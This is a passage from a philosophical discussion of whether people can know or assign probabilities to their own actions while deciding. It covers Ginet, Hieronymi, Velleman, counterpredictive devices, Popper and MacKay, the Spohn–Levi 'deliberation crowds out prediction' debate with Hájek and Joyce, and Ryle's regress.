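Hunt reads Ginet as arguing that the hiker already has what a decision would give him, an attitude with the content "I will take the left path". Hunt replies that intending and believing must differ either in their content or in the attitude taken to the same content, and that either way a person can have the belief without the intention. Cognitivists can't give quite this reply, because they hold that an intention is a belief. On their view, a hiker who already believes that he will go left can't acquire that belief by deciding, but he can come to hold it on a new basis. He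 may have expected to go left because he always does, and now expect it because he has seen that the left path goes past the lake.

Hunt objects to Taylor that there are more than two ways to form a belief about one's future actions. People have formed such beliefs from tea leaves, fortune-tellers and supposed premonitions, and a blow on the head might also produce one. These examples are not enough to refute Taylor, who was writing about knowledge, which tea leaves don't provide. But Taylor's list also omits a legitimate source of knowledge, which is being told what one will do by a friend who knows one well.

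### From "I will" to "I have no alternative"

Hunt takes more seriously an argument he credits mainly to Kapitan. It holds that the hiker's belief about his path leads him to a further belief that stops him from deliberating. To deliberate about the left path, the hiker must assume that he would take it if he chose to and not otherwise. Kapitan uses an example to show that deliberation requires more than this assumption. Nadia goes into an ice cream shop believing that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, chocolate gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she no longer regards chocolate as an open alternative.

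Kapitan concludes that a deliberator must also regard each option as contingent, meaning that some relevant set of facts implies neither that he will take it nor that he won't. In Hunt's account of the theory, the relevant set is what the deliberator believes. Once the hiker believes that he will take the left path, his beliefs imply that he will, because every statement implies itself. He can then no longer regard going left as contingent.

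Hunt asks why that particular belief should be in the set. A hiker who has already decided to go left may treat this as fixed when he works out where to have lunch, but then the matter is closed *because* he decided. To stop him from deciding, his belief that he will go left would have to give him a good reason to think that he has no alternative. Let P be "I will take the left path", and let □P mean that P is true in every future the hiker now has the power to bring about. He would then need to reason from P to □P. It is easy to confuse two claims here:

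□(P → P): in every future open to him, if he goes left, he goes left.

P → □P: if he goes left, then he goes left in every future open to him.

Hunt gives the example of a soldier in a foxhole who reasons that either a bullet will kill him or none will, so there is no point in keeping his head down. The premise is trivially true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Hunt suspects that the idea that we can't deliberate about what we know we will do has the same appeal, and that people who have spotted the fallacy can soon fall for it again.

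A subtler fatalist argues that if the hiker is going to go left, this was already true before he was born, and nobody can change the past. Hunt answers with a distinction from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. The sentence "It was true a century ago that he would go left" is about the past only in its wording, because its truth depends on what he does at the fork.

The argument is stronger if an infallible God believed a century ago that the hiker would go left, because a past belief does seem to be a genuine past event that nobody can now change. Hunt doesn't settle whether this argument works. He concludes that unless it does, a rational person can believe she will do something without having to think she has no alternative. The same goes for God, who some philosophers had thought could not decide anything because he foreknows all his own actions.

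There is also a simpler reason to doubt that certainty closes a question in the way Ginet and Taylor need. Soteriou observes that someone who has decided what to do tomorrow still thinks she is free to change her plans, even without new evidence. She has settled what she will do, but she thinks it remains up to her until she has done it.

### The friend's forecast

Hieronymi gives everyday cases in which people are certain of a decision they have not yet made. You may be certain you will take the job or marry your partner, because you know what you care about and which considerations will convince you. Such confidence can be a reason for another decision. For example, someone may agree to testify partly because she is sure she will tell the truth when the time comes.

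A defender of Ginet's view can say that these people have already decided. When you think over the reasons that will convince you to take the job, they convince you then, so your certainty comes from your decision. The witness is certain only that *if* she agrees to testify, she will tell the truth. Before she agrees, she isn't certain that she will testify.

Hieronymi grants that this is a real difficulty. A close friend predicts what you will do by working out how you will respond to the facts. If you predict it the same way, you consider those facts yourself and may well end up deciding. Hieronymi therefore uses testimony as a case in which the prediction doesn't rest on the person's own view of the reasons. A woman is wondering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and the woman trusts her friend's judgement. "Yes, I know I will," she admits. She may even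 make a few plans on that basis. But the decision is momentous and complicated, and she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to. Like a second friend who has heard the prediction from the first, the woman is confident that she will adopt but has not formed an intention to do so.

Hieronymi also gives a variation on the case of the chip that is more fanciful but harder to explain away. A woman who struggles to keep up her morning walks pays neuroscientists to ensure that she will decide to go for one at half past seven each day. One cold morning she looks at the weather and her warm coffee and decides to stay on the couch. She remains confident that the scientists will get her to change her mind, and at half past seven she thinks that she might as well go. Just before then, she has decided *against* walking, so her certainty that she will go can't come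 from a decision to go, even if she made one when she paid the fee.

The woman with the friend can still deliberate if she already knows the answer, just as a pupil who has looked up 17 × 23 in the back of the book and found 391 can still do the multiplication. The pupil isn't pretending, and working it out will help her understand the result better. If she gets 381, she will have to doubt either the book or her working. Similarly, if the woman's reflections turned firmly against adoption, she would have to doubt her friend. That doesn't show that she is uncertain now, since we can know something and still be prepared to give it up if we meet strong evidence against it.

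The comparison fails in one respect. The answer to the sum is 391 whether or not the pupil works it out, but if the woman stops deliberating and waits for the forecast to come true, it may well turn out false, because her friend was predicting what she would decide after careful thought. Ginet was therefore right that knowing what one will do can't replace deciding to do it, but he was wrong to infer that the knowledge can't come before the decision. Knowledge that comes before the decision isn't practical knowledge, and neither was the belief of the student with the chip.

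### Two senses of "open"

The argument from "nothing left to decide" gains some of its force from an ambiguity in the word "open". As Hieronymi's reply about the chip brought out, it can mean either "dependent on one's decision" or "uncertain". All four combinations are possible:

| | Depends on her decision | Doesn't depend on her decision |
|---|---|---|
| **She is certain of it** | She will adopt the child | She will die one day |
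| **She is uncertain of it** | She may take up the piano | She may develop an inherited illness |

When an outcome doesn't depend on a person's decision, Hieronymi recommends what she calls the fatalistic attitude, which means acknowledging this and planning around it. This applies to the illness as much as to death, so there is no point in deliberating about an outcome that doesn't depend on the person, whether or not she is certain what it will be.

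This suggests a different account of Nadia. She can be certain that she won't choose chocolate while recognising that the outcome depends on her choice. If she doesn't deliberate, it is because the rash and the taste are such obvious reasons against chocolate. If the shop announced that it had only chocolate left, she might start to wonder whether one scoop would be so bad, and her earlier certainty wouldn't prevent this.

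In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink grants that if someone already knows the result of her deliberation, we would expect her to have already decided. But people don't always have in mind what they know. The woman could remember her friend's forecast, turn to other things, and later go back to deliberating without thinking of it. Fink admits that this may seem "a little schizophrenic". His compromise would save the fifth step of the argument, but the woman doesn't seem to need to put the forecast out of mind. As Hieronymi describes her, she gradually comes to see the reasons for adopting, and this strengthens her trust in the forecast because it shows how well her friend knows her.

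### Epistemic freedom

Velleman also holds that a person can still decide what to do when there is conclusive evidence about what she will do, but for a different reason. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) explains Velleman's view with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. She is somewhat inclined to do each. Because Velleman thinks that people are inclined to do what they expect to do, believing that she will go to bed may be enough to make her go, and believing that she will stay up may be enough to make her stay up. She can therefore choose between two incompatible beliefs, and whichever she adopts will be true. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom".

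Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's contrast between two ways the future might be open. It is *causally* open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't necessitate any one outcome. It is *epistemically* open if they don't require a person to describe it in one particular way in order to be right. Tamsin's evening could be causally closed but epistemically open. Velleman thinks people confuse the two. Because Tamsin would be right whether she said "I'll go to bed" or "I'll stay up", she thinks either could happen.

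Velleman uses an example adapted from Anscombe to show how, without contradiction, the evidence could guarantee one outcome while a person would still be right to predict another. A doctor tells a patient where the nurse is about to take him, and the nurse, who is listening, treats this as an instruction. Suppose we have conclusive evidence that the patient will go to the operating theatre. That evidence shows that the doctor will say "theatre" and that the nurse will follow whatever the doctor says. So if the doctor had said "ward", he would have been right too.

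So Tamsin could know she was going to bed and still be free, in Velleman's sense, to conclude that she will stay up. Fernandes contrasts Velleman's view with ignorance accounts, on which options seem open to us only because we don't know which we will choose. On those accounts, if someone reliable tells Tamsin that she will go to bed and she believes it, she can no longer sensibly deliberate about whether to go.

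One of Fernandes's objections to Velleman is that beliefs based on evidence can also be self-fulfilling. If Tamsin's partner says that she will go to bed and she believes him, her belief may lead her to go, just as it might if she had formed it by deciding. So being entitled to adopt a self-fulfilling belief can't explain why we feel free when we decide but not when we accept a forecast. Like Grice and Langton, Fernandes also objects that knowing a belief would be justified once you had it doesn't justify you in forming it.

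Fernandes also describes Raamy, who is so stubborn about doing what he expects to do that he would swim in a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. But he is too frightened of crocodiles to form that belief, and he knows this, so swimming doesn't seem open to him. Epistemic freedom therefore isn't enough to make an option seem open. The person must also feel able to form the belief, and that feeling is close to what Velleman set out to explain.

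Fernandes considers ignorance accounts more promising, but the case of the woman with the trusted friend counts against them, because her options still seem open to her. A better explanation is that she thinks they depend on her decision. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, points out that before people decide, they usually intend to decide *what* to do, not to decide on one option in particular. He quotes the philosopher Jenann Ismael, who compares deciding to trying to follow a path in the sand made by your own footsteps. You can't stray from the path, but you have nothing to guide you either. The woman can learn from her friend's forecast which option she will choose, but not what would make it a good choice, which is what she is trying to find out.

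### Telling three hikers where they will go

The friend's forecast was still true after she told the woman about it, but not every forecast stays true once it is announced. Suppose three hikers come to the fork one after another, and a companion tells each of them either "You will go left" or "You will go right". The contrary hiker does the opposite of what the companion says, the compliant hiker does what she says, and the indifferent hiker, who wants to see the lake, goes left whatever she says.

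| | She says "left" | She says "right" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrary** | He goes right | He goes left | Neither |
| **Compliant** | He goes left | He goes right | Both |
| **Indifferent** | He goes left | He goes left | "Left" only |

If f(a) is the path a hiker takes after hearing that they will take path a, the announcement is correct when f(a) = a. With two paths, there are only four ways to respond: the hiker can take the announced path, contrarily take the other one, or be indifferent to the announcement and always go left or always go right. Only the contrary response makes every announcement false.

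A machine doesn't need free will to do the opposite of what someone predicts. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that flashes green when someone enters the prediction "red", and red when someone enters "green". Such a box would be easy to build. Knowing more about the box or calculating faster doesn't help the predictor, because the box always responds after receiving the prediction.

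Yet the contrary hiker is easy to predict in secret. The companion can write in her notebook, "I'll say 'left', and he'll go right." She will be correct as long as he doesn't read it. If he does, he can defy the note just as he can defy what she says aloud. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a similar rebel called Bob. A machine predicts his actions with 99 per cent accuracy when he hasn't seen its predictions, but if the researchers show him one, he tries to make it false.

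Even if the laws of nature and the past fix everything that happens, nothing guarantees that what a predictor tells the contrary hiker will match which way he goes. This can look like a paradox, because a perfect predictor should be able to work out what he will do and tell him. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* says that no one can accurately predict the box's output, feed the prediction to the box, and still have the box work properly. A being outside the universe could predict the output, since its prediction would never reach the box. Dorst still wants an explanation of why a perfect predictor *inside* the universe couldn't. Ismael's explanation is that such a predictor could never know enough, because however many facts it gathered about the past, it couldn't rule out an influence it had missed.

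An agent that predicts its own actions can't hide the predictions from itself. Suppose Bob is both the machine that predicts and the rebel who does the opposite of what he knows has been predicted. If he predicts that he will go left, he goes right, so he must fail either to predict himself or to rebel. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* suggests that he may fail to rebel, if he can't help predicting his action accurately between forming the intention and acting on it. But he would make that prediction after deciding, so it wouldn't help him know what he will do before he has decided.

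The other two hikers have no such trouble. The indifferent hiker can predict that he will go left, and his prediction will be correct because it makes no difference to what he does. Likewise, the woman with the trusted friend would have adopted the child even if her friend had said nothing. If her friend's confidence would have annoyed her into refusing, the friend's prediction would have been correct only as long as the friend didn't tell her.

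The compliant hiker can study the paths and his own habits for as long as he likes, but whichever way he predicts he will go, he will be right, because his prediction determines which way he goes. Before he makes that prediction, he can work out what he will do only by working out what he will predict. Tamsin, as Velleman describes her, is compliant towards her own expectations in the same way.

### Popper and MacKay

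Two earlier arguments claim that the difficulty affects every agent, not just contrary ones. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predicting machine could fully predict its own future states, even if physics were strictly deterministic. Making a prediction changes the machine's state, so it needs a further prediction to account for the change, and that prediction changes its state again. Fink replies that the machine might find a prediction that already takes its own effects into account. In the fork example, that means finding an announcement for which f(a) = a. Two of the hikers have such an announcement and the contrary hiker doesn't, so neither Popper's conclusion nor Fink's hope holds for every choice.

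Popper also appealed to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems. Takács revives the argument and concludes that a physical agent's prediction of itself is "objectively impossible". That may be true of predicting everything about oneself, but it is too strong for a single choice between two paths, which the indifferent hiker predicts correctly.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay made a related argument in the 1960s that human choices are free even if the brain is deterministic. Suppose a scientist predicts from the state of a hiker's brain that he will go left. If she tells him and he believes her, his brain is no longer in the state she based her prediction on. MacKay concluded that nobody can make a prediction that the hiker is bound to accept. According to a post on the philosophy blog The Grice Club (2011), his test is whether the hiker would be correct to believe the prediction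 and mistaken to disbelieve it. Observers who don't tell the hiker about the prediction can be bound to accept it, but on MacKay's view the hiker is not.

The compliant hiker fits MacKay's argument well. He would be correct to believe that he will go left, but if he believed that he would go right, he would be correct about that instead. The indifferent hiker doesn't fit it, because he would be right to believe that he will go left and wrong to deny it. Hearing the prediction changes his brain but not his path. MacKay's argument may apply to a full description of the hiker's brain, since believing the description would alter what it describes. But a change in his brain need not change his action, because many different brain states could lead a person down the same path. Fink similarly complains that MacKay ignores predictions that would remain true after someone had communicated them.

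Suppose a hiker defies every forecast of where he will go, including his own, but reliably carries out his decisions. He predicts from his habits that he will go left, and therefore decides to go right. On the decision account, he now knows that he will go right. On Grice's view, this knowledge would be another forecast, inferred from his decision, so he would have to exempt it from his defiance or change his decision. Either way, he can't know which path he will take until he has decided. Ginet's conclusion is true of this hiker, but only because he defies forecasts.

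## Can you give your own options probabilities while choosing?

People who are still deciding are rarely certain what they will do, but they often have some idea. A diner hesitating over a wine list might say there is a 70 per cent chance that she will have the red. That figure is her credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability. In 1977 the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that it makes no sense to ascribe such a credence to someone who is choosing. Isaac Levi defends a similar view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Ginet and Taylor had denied only that the diner could already know which wine she would choose, whereas Spohn and Levi deny that she can even have a credence about it. The waiter may still have a credence about her choice, and Levi allows her one about tomorrow's wine if she isn't choosing it yet.

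### Impossible, irrational or useless

The slogan could mean that the diner can't have a credence about her choice, that she would be irrational to have one, or that it wouldn't help her choose. The first is hard to believe. Hájek points out in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* that, while deliberating, she can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that she is less likely still to have a shot of petrol. He takes the slogan to mean that such credences are irrational, and argues that they aren't.

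In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all. He reads Spohn and Levi as arguing for the strong thesis on the grounds that probabilities for her own options would be incoherent.

Levi objects that this misstates their view. The diner can have a credence about her choice without contradicting herself, but it is a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. He also corrects the weak thesis to say that she must regard each option as a serious possibility, which it can be even if its probability is 0, just as a fair coin could in principle land heads forever. Levi still accepts the strong thesis as a rule about what credences she should have, but he defends it by appealing to the purpose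 of credences.

### Betting on your own choice

The betting argument starts from an old way of measuring credences. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, explain that a bet is fair for someone if she would willingly take either side of it. Suppose a bet pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and she would be equally willing to buy or sell it for £7. Her credence in rain is then 0.7. If the bet paid £100, her fair price should be £70.

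Now suppose she can bet on what she herself is about to do. Option A is worth 10 to her and option B is worth 8. A bet on B pays S if she does B, and it costs xS, a fraction x of the stake. If she takes the bet and does B, she gets 8, plus the stake, minus the price. If she ignores the bet and does A, she gets 10. So taking the bet and doing B is better only when

8 + S(1 − x) > 10

Her net gain from the bet, S(1 − x), therefore has to be more than 2. This gives the following limits on what she should pay:

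| Stake | Price at which she breaks even | Price as a fraction of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

The break-even price is always the stake minus 2, because she loses 2 by doing B instead of A. It depends on the stake and on how much she prefers A, and doesn't measure how likely she thought B was before anyone mentioned a bet. If the last column measured her credence that she will do B, she would be 50 per cent sure of it when offered the small bet and 98 per cent sure when offered the large one.

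*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) finds the same result in Frank Ramsey's theory from the 1920s, which defines credences by the gambles a person would choose. Within that theory, a bet on your own present choice just adds a reward to one of your options. Ramsey himself remarked that what you are about to do is not "an intellectual problem" for you, since you can make it true or false.

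### Can a credence exist if no bet can measure it?

Rabinowicz first objects that Spohn's argument assumes too much confidence on the agent's part. Suppose the stake is 10 and the price is 5. If the agent takes the bet and does B, she gets 13. If she takes the bet but does A, she gets 5, when she could have had 10 without betting. So she should take the bet only if she is at least 62.5 per cent confident that she would then do B. To ignore this risk, she would have to be certain that she will act rationally. She would then be certain which option she will take, and the weak thesis rules that out.

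He then repairs the argument. Before the offer, she thinks she will probably do A. Once someone offers her a good enough bet on B, she expects to take it and do B, so the offer has changed the probability it was supposed to measure. But Rabinowicz points out that a bet on tomorrow's wine could also change what she expects to drink tomorrow, and Levi doesn't want to forbid credences about that. We could avoid the problem by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, but this doesn't work if she chooses the wine and the bet at the same moment, because she has no time to forget.

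Rabinowicz therefore concedes that nobody has a betting rate for an option she is currently choosing. He concludes that someone can have a credence without a corresponding betting rate. Hájek, for example, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if a million dollars depended on it, he imagines he would still be awake at five in the morning, pounding his pillow. The bet would destroy the confidence he had before it was offered. This seems to defeat the argument that people have no credences about their options because they can't bet on them.

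Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure such a credence without disturbing it. The agent agrees either to buy or to sell a bet on B at a fixed price, with no idea which the other party will require. Suppose the bet pays 10 if she does B, the price is C, and her credence in B is 0.3. Buying the bet is then worth 3 − C to her, and selling it is worth C − 3. If she wants to avoid an expected loss either way, she will agree only when C is 3, which reveals her credence of 0.3. Since she can't tell whether doing B would win or lose her money, the agreement gives her no new motive to do it or avoid it. He admits that people almost never have so little idea of what the other party will want.

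### Betting on the better option

Levi's own argument uses a bet on A that costs 9 and pays 10. If the agent takes the bet and then does A, she ends up with 11. The bet would still be worth taking at 9.99, so she should pay anything up to the full stake. If this price measured her credence, she would be certain that she would do A. B would no longer be a serious possibility for her, and so, on Levi's view, no longer one of her options. Rules of rational choice are supposed to tell people which of their options to reject, but she would have none left to reject. Levi concludes that she shouldn't have credences about her options if she is going to use those credences to work out what things are worth.

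Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do A and bet on it is different from being willing just to bet on it. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Levi answers that his agent controls both the bet and the act and chooses them together, so she has no room for doubt. If she considers the bet separately, she is no longer deliberating about A. Levi is probably right about what she should pay for the combination. But that price then shows only which combination she prefers. It doesn't measure how likely she thinks A is, for the same reason that the prices in the table don't.

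Hájek questions whether the diner would be certain of A. A rational diner needn't be sure that she will choose rationally. Even if she is sure that she will choose the better wine, she may not have worked out yet which one that is. Someone who saw at once what was best wouldn't need to deliberate, so he says the slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation". He adds that the diner can be certain she won't order the white and still be able to order it.

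### Are these probabilities any use?

Spohn had a simpler argument that doesn't depend on betting. A person chooses the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". If the red wine is worth 10 to the diner and the white is worth 8, she should have the red whether she thinks she is 70 per cent or 7 per cent likely to order it. Her credence makes no difference to her decision, so Spohn saw no sense in ascribing it to her.

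Rabinowicz asks why someone choosing a wine would lose a harmless credence about what she will choose. She had evidence about her own habits when she sat down, and opening the wine list gives her no reason to doubt it. The credence may even save her time, because she can sensibly give little thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she thinks she is very unlikely to choose.

The American decision theorist James Joyce finds a more important use for such credences. His *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) holds that deliberating agents are "free to believe what they want about their own actions". Liu and Price set out his reasons, which date from a 2002 paper. To see ordering the red as under her control, the diner must believe that she will order it if she decides to and won't if she decides not to. She makes that decision by coming to believe "I decide on the red".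 She becomes more confident of this as the red looks better to her, and when she is certain of it, she has decided. Joyce borrows from Velleman the idea that this isn't wishful thinking, because the belief makes itself true.

The part about control doesn't require a credence about what she will decide. Someone with no view about whether it will rain can still be sure that the match will be off if it does. Liu and Price make this point by noting that we can take conditional probabilities as basic. So the case for such credences rests mainly on his view that deciding is a way of coming to believe something, which defenders of Bratman's account of intention will reject.

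A different argument for giving your own options probabilities requires no theory of intention. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses an example by Andy Egan in which someone has a gun aimed at a bad king. If she shoots and kills him, a golden age follows, worth 10; if she shoots and misses, she faces torture, worth −10; and if she does nothing, things stay as they are, worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like her have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. The lesion also gives many of them the nerve to shoot, and 70 per cent of people with it do, compared with 10 per cent of people without it.

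At first she thinks she has a 0.3 chance of having the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

This is better than doing nothing, and she starts to lean towards shooting. But 75 per cent of those who shoot have the lesion, so the more likely she thinks she is to shoot, the more likely she should think it that she would miss. When her credence that she has the lesion reaches 0.5, shooting is worth no more than doing nothing. If she keeps to the statistics on how often people with and without the lesion shoot, her credence that she will shoot is then

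0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

Joyce thinks the agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because it leaves out the evidence her own leaning gives about her aim. He thinks she should keep revising the calculation until her leaning no longer changes the values of her options.

Levi refuses to count a related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, as a proper decision problem, and he might say the same about the lesion. But milder versions are common. Someone who notices at midnight that he is about to send an angry email may take this as a sign that he is too tired to judge whether sending it is wise. His expectation that he will send it is then evidence about how sending it would turn out. Spohn was right that "I'll probably do it" is not by itself a reason to do something, but the thought can still be useful to the person deciding.

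Hájek lists other uses for credences about one's own options. Some theories of games assume that every player knows the probability of each player's moves, including her own. One of these theories includes a small chance that a player's hand will "tremble" and make the wrong move. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which Joyce adapts for the lesion case, deliberating largely consists of revising these credences. The agent raises her credence in an option if it looks better than her present mixture of inclinations, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes. Such credences can therefore be useful to theorists, but it doesn't follow that the diner has them.

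### Credences that vanish at seven o'clock

If the diner can have no credence about her wine while she is choosing it, she must lose any credence she had earlier. Hájek imagines thinking in the afternoon that he is 50 per cent likely to have red wine with dinner. On this view, he loses that credence when he starts to deliberate at seven, and forms a new one when he has chosen. But on the standard theory, credences change only in response to evidence, and starting to think about wine isn't evidence.

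The gap also spreads to other beliefs. Hájek supposes that he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and that his wife will worry if he goes to Iraq. Say that his credence that she will worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq and 0.1 if he goes to Italy. If he also has a credence of 0.3 that she will worry, we can calculate his credence that he will go to Iraq:

(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

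So if the man can't have a credence about his destination, he can't have one about his wife's worrying either. The author acknowledges that defenders of the thesis could accept this.

Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), think such gaps are harmless and familiar. Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75 per cent confident would now be misleading, but she hasn't reached a new figure. An airport arrivals board is in a similar state while its flaps are spinning. If Miss Marple still remembers the 75 per cent, we can choose whether to keep calling it her credence.

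The comparison makes the gap less mysterious, but Miss Marple has new evidence and the diner doesn't. Liu and Price accept this difference and explain it by transparency, meaning that a person normally answers "what will I do?" by considering what to do. In their example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, they say, the second question just repeats the first. An app on his phone could predict his order from his past breakfasts, but the app isn't part of him in the relevant sense, because it doesn't share responsibility for his decision.

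They think much of the remaining dispute is verbal. Levi doesn't deny that the diner can gradually come to intend to order the red, and Joyce doesn't think her intention must match the evidence of her habits. Levi and Joyce disagree about whether to call the growing intention a belief. This seems right about the two of them, but whether an intention is a belief is a substantive question, as the arguments about forgetful people showed.

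Transparency also supports less than Liu and Price claim. A guest who has ordered toast every morning for a week can say "I expect so, but let me think" when asked if he'll have it again. If he asks the owner to leave the toaster on while he thinks, he is acting on that expectation, so it is more than a record of what he used to believe. Hájek reports that Huw Price later suggested a deliberating agent may have such credences after all, but in a "muted" form that doesn't guide her decision. The guest's credence guides his request about the toaster, but he still has to decide whether to order toast.

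### When the choice is hard

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, complains that Hájek concentrates on easy choices, such as wine and toast, and so misses the most plausible version of the thesis. She also complains that he parodies the argument from agency, which she thinks is the best one for it. Her version starts from difficult actions, like those Marušić discusses. One of her examples is a woman considering a career in philosophy. Women hold an estimated 16.6 per cent of full-time jobs in the subject, and they are more likely than men to leave at several stages. Vavova agrees with Marušić that the woman shouldn't simply adopt a bookmaker's odds about something that is up to her. But if the woman ignores the statistics, she may not find the support that would help her stay.

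Vavova concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction without ruling it out. The woman can rationally have a credence that she will leave, but that credence should matter to her differently than it would to a bookmaker. Vavova sketches two possible differences. The woman might be less confident that she will leave than the statistics suggest, because staying is up to her, or she might treat the statistics as weaker evidence than, say, lottery odds.

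The first suggestion is doubtful, since staying was partly up to many of the women in the statistics too, and some of them left. The second is more promising, because the woman may have plans and reasons that the statistics don't reflect. But it doesn't depend on the idea that deliberation crowds out prediction. Hájek could accept that she has a credence about leaving and that she shouldn't let it settle her decision. Vavova adds a good reason for her to keep the credence in mind, which is that she has to decide how much help to arrange, like the smoker choosing between patches and a clinic.

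### A forecast or a decision in progress?

While Ruth is wondering whether to catch the six o'clock train, her confidence that she will may rise from 0.5 to 0.7. She could be forecasting what she will do because she has noticed herself looking at the clock, and a colleague who noticed it too might also say 0.7. Or she could still be deciding, and leaning towards going home as supper begins to look better than the drinks.

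New information can change an agent's forecast of what she will do without changing how strongly she leans towards doing it. If she remembers that she stayed for the last five leaving drinks although she had meant to go home, she should lower her forecast of going home, but she has no less reason to want supper. If she learns that supper is yesterday's leftovers, she may lean less towards taking the train, and her forecast should fall as a result. She could even lean strongly towards going home while expecting to stay. A single figure can't represent both her inclination and her forecast, so philosophers who use one unsurprisingly disagree about what it measures. Joyce uses it for both at different times. In his lesion example, the probabilities of acts are predictions while the agent deliberates, but they measure the relative strength of her motives once she has taken everything into account.

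The decision account can allow Ruth both states, because at 0.7 she hasn't decided, however we interpret the number. Her later knowledge of what she will do doesn't have to rest on a forecast she made before deciding. Grice's followers could object that her final belief is only the last in a series of forecasts, each inferred from how strongly she leans towards the action.

That doesn't fit a diner who likes the red and the white equally. She has thought about both, has nothing more to find out, and is 50 per cent confident of each. Then she picks the red, and at once she is almost certain that she will have it. Her leanings can't explain the change, because they were evenly balanced. A follower of Grice can still say that she has learned one new fact, that she has picked the red, and infers from it that she will have it. But she made that fact true by choosing, and until she did, neither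 she nor the waiter could have predicted it with more than 50 per cent confidence.

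## Does knowing what you will do require words?

Most of the people in the examples so far put their decisions into words. Ruth texts her neighbour that she will be on the six o'clock train, and the diner tells the waiter that she will have the red. But people also do many things on purpose without saying anything about them, even to themselves. A driver sees a child run into the road and brakes. A chess player who is short of time loses a knight and immediately captures the piece that took it. A man on his way home gets off the bus at his usual stop while thinking about a film.

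None of them weighed reasons first. If they still knew what they were going to do, then people can know what they will do by deciding it, without deliberating or using words, and perhaps some animals can too.

### Deliberate action without deliberation

Acting deliberately means acting on purpose and knowing beforehand that you will. This is different from having deliberated and from having put a decision into words. With more time on her clock, the chess player might deliberate without words, comparing two captures by picturing the positions they lead to. And someone can mutter "Right, time to get up" without having decided to, and stay in bed.

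Some writers use "deliberate" differently. *The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2014) counts an action as deliberate only if it follows deliberation or a decision. Its examples of intentional behaviour without either include opening the door on the way out and getting on the bus one has been waiting for. In everyday English, "deliberate" can also mean simply "intentional". A footballer who means to trip his opponent commits a deliberate foul, however little thought he gives it.

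The claim that such actions involve no decision is a greater threat to the decision account. If the man on the bus never decided to get off at his stop, his knowledge that he will get off there can't come from deciding to. A defender can reply that people can settle whether to do something without asking themselves the question or noticing that they have answered it. The man closes his book when the bus passes the church, a minute before his stop. If a colleague asked where he was getting off, he would answer at once, and he would have settled the matter before being asked.

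The driver is a harder case. Her braking isn't a reflex like the patient's knee jerk, because she would have held off if she had seen that the "child" was a plastic bag. But she brakes within a second or so, and there may be no moment when she knows she will brake but hasn't yet started. If so, she brakes intentionally and knows what she is doing, but the decision account doesn't apply to her, because it is about knowing beforehand. The chess player has slightly longer, and as her hand crosses the board, she already knows which piece she is going to take.

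### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligent action can't always begin with a separate act of thinking. His argument, often called Ryle's regress, goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first think intelligently about what to do.
2. Thinking about what to do is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
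3. So before they can think intelligently about what to do, they must think intelligently about how to think about it, and so on without end.
4. So nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Even when the chess player stops to think, she considers two or three sensible captures and ignores dozens of silly moves. If she needed another round of thought to pick out the sensible ones, she would run out of time.

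The same reasoning applies to words. Suppose people could do something deliberately only after telling themselves that they were going to do it. If telling themselves were also a deliberate act, they would first have to tell themselves that they were going to do that, and so on without end. The regress stops if the words simply come to mind, but then it is hard to see why they would make the action that follows deliberate.

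Ryle's argument shows only that some intelligent acts don't come from an earlier act of thinking, not which ones. It also leaves open whether an agent must *have* a language, even if she doesn't use it every time she acts.

Marušić and Schwenkler reach a similar view from their theory of intention. They hold that an intention can rest on practical reasons "even if there was no conscious or explicit deliberation leading up to it". If asked why she took the piece, the chess player can reply that she wanted to win back the material, although she didn't think this in words before she moved. Kieran Setiya likewise stresses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that knowing what one is doing need not involve conscious belief. The man on the bus can know where he will get off while consciously thinking about the film.

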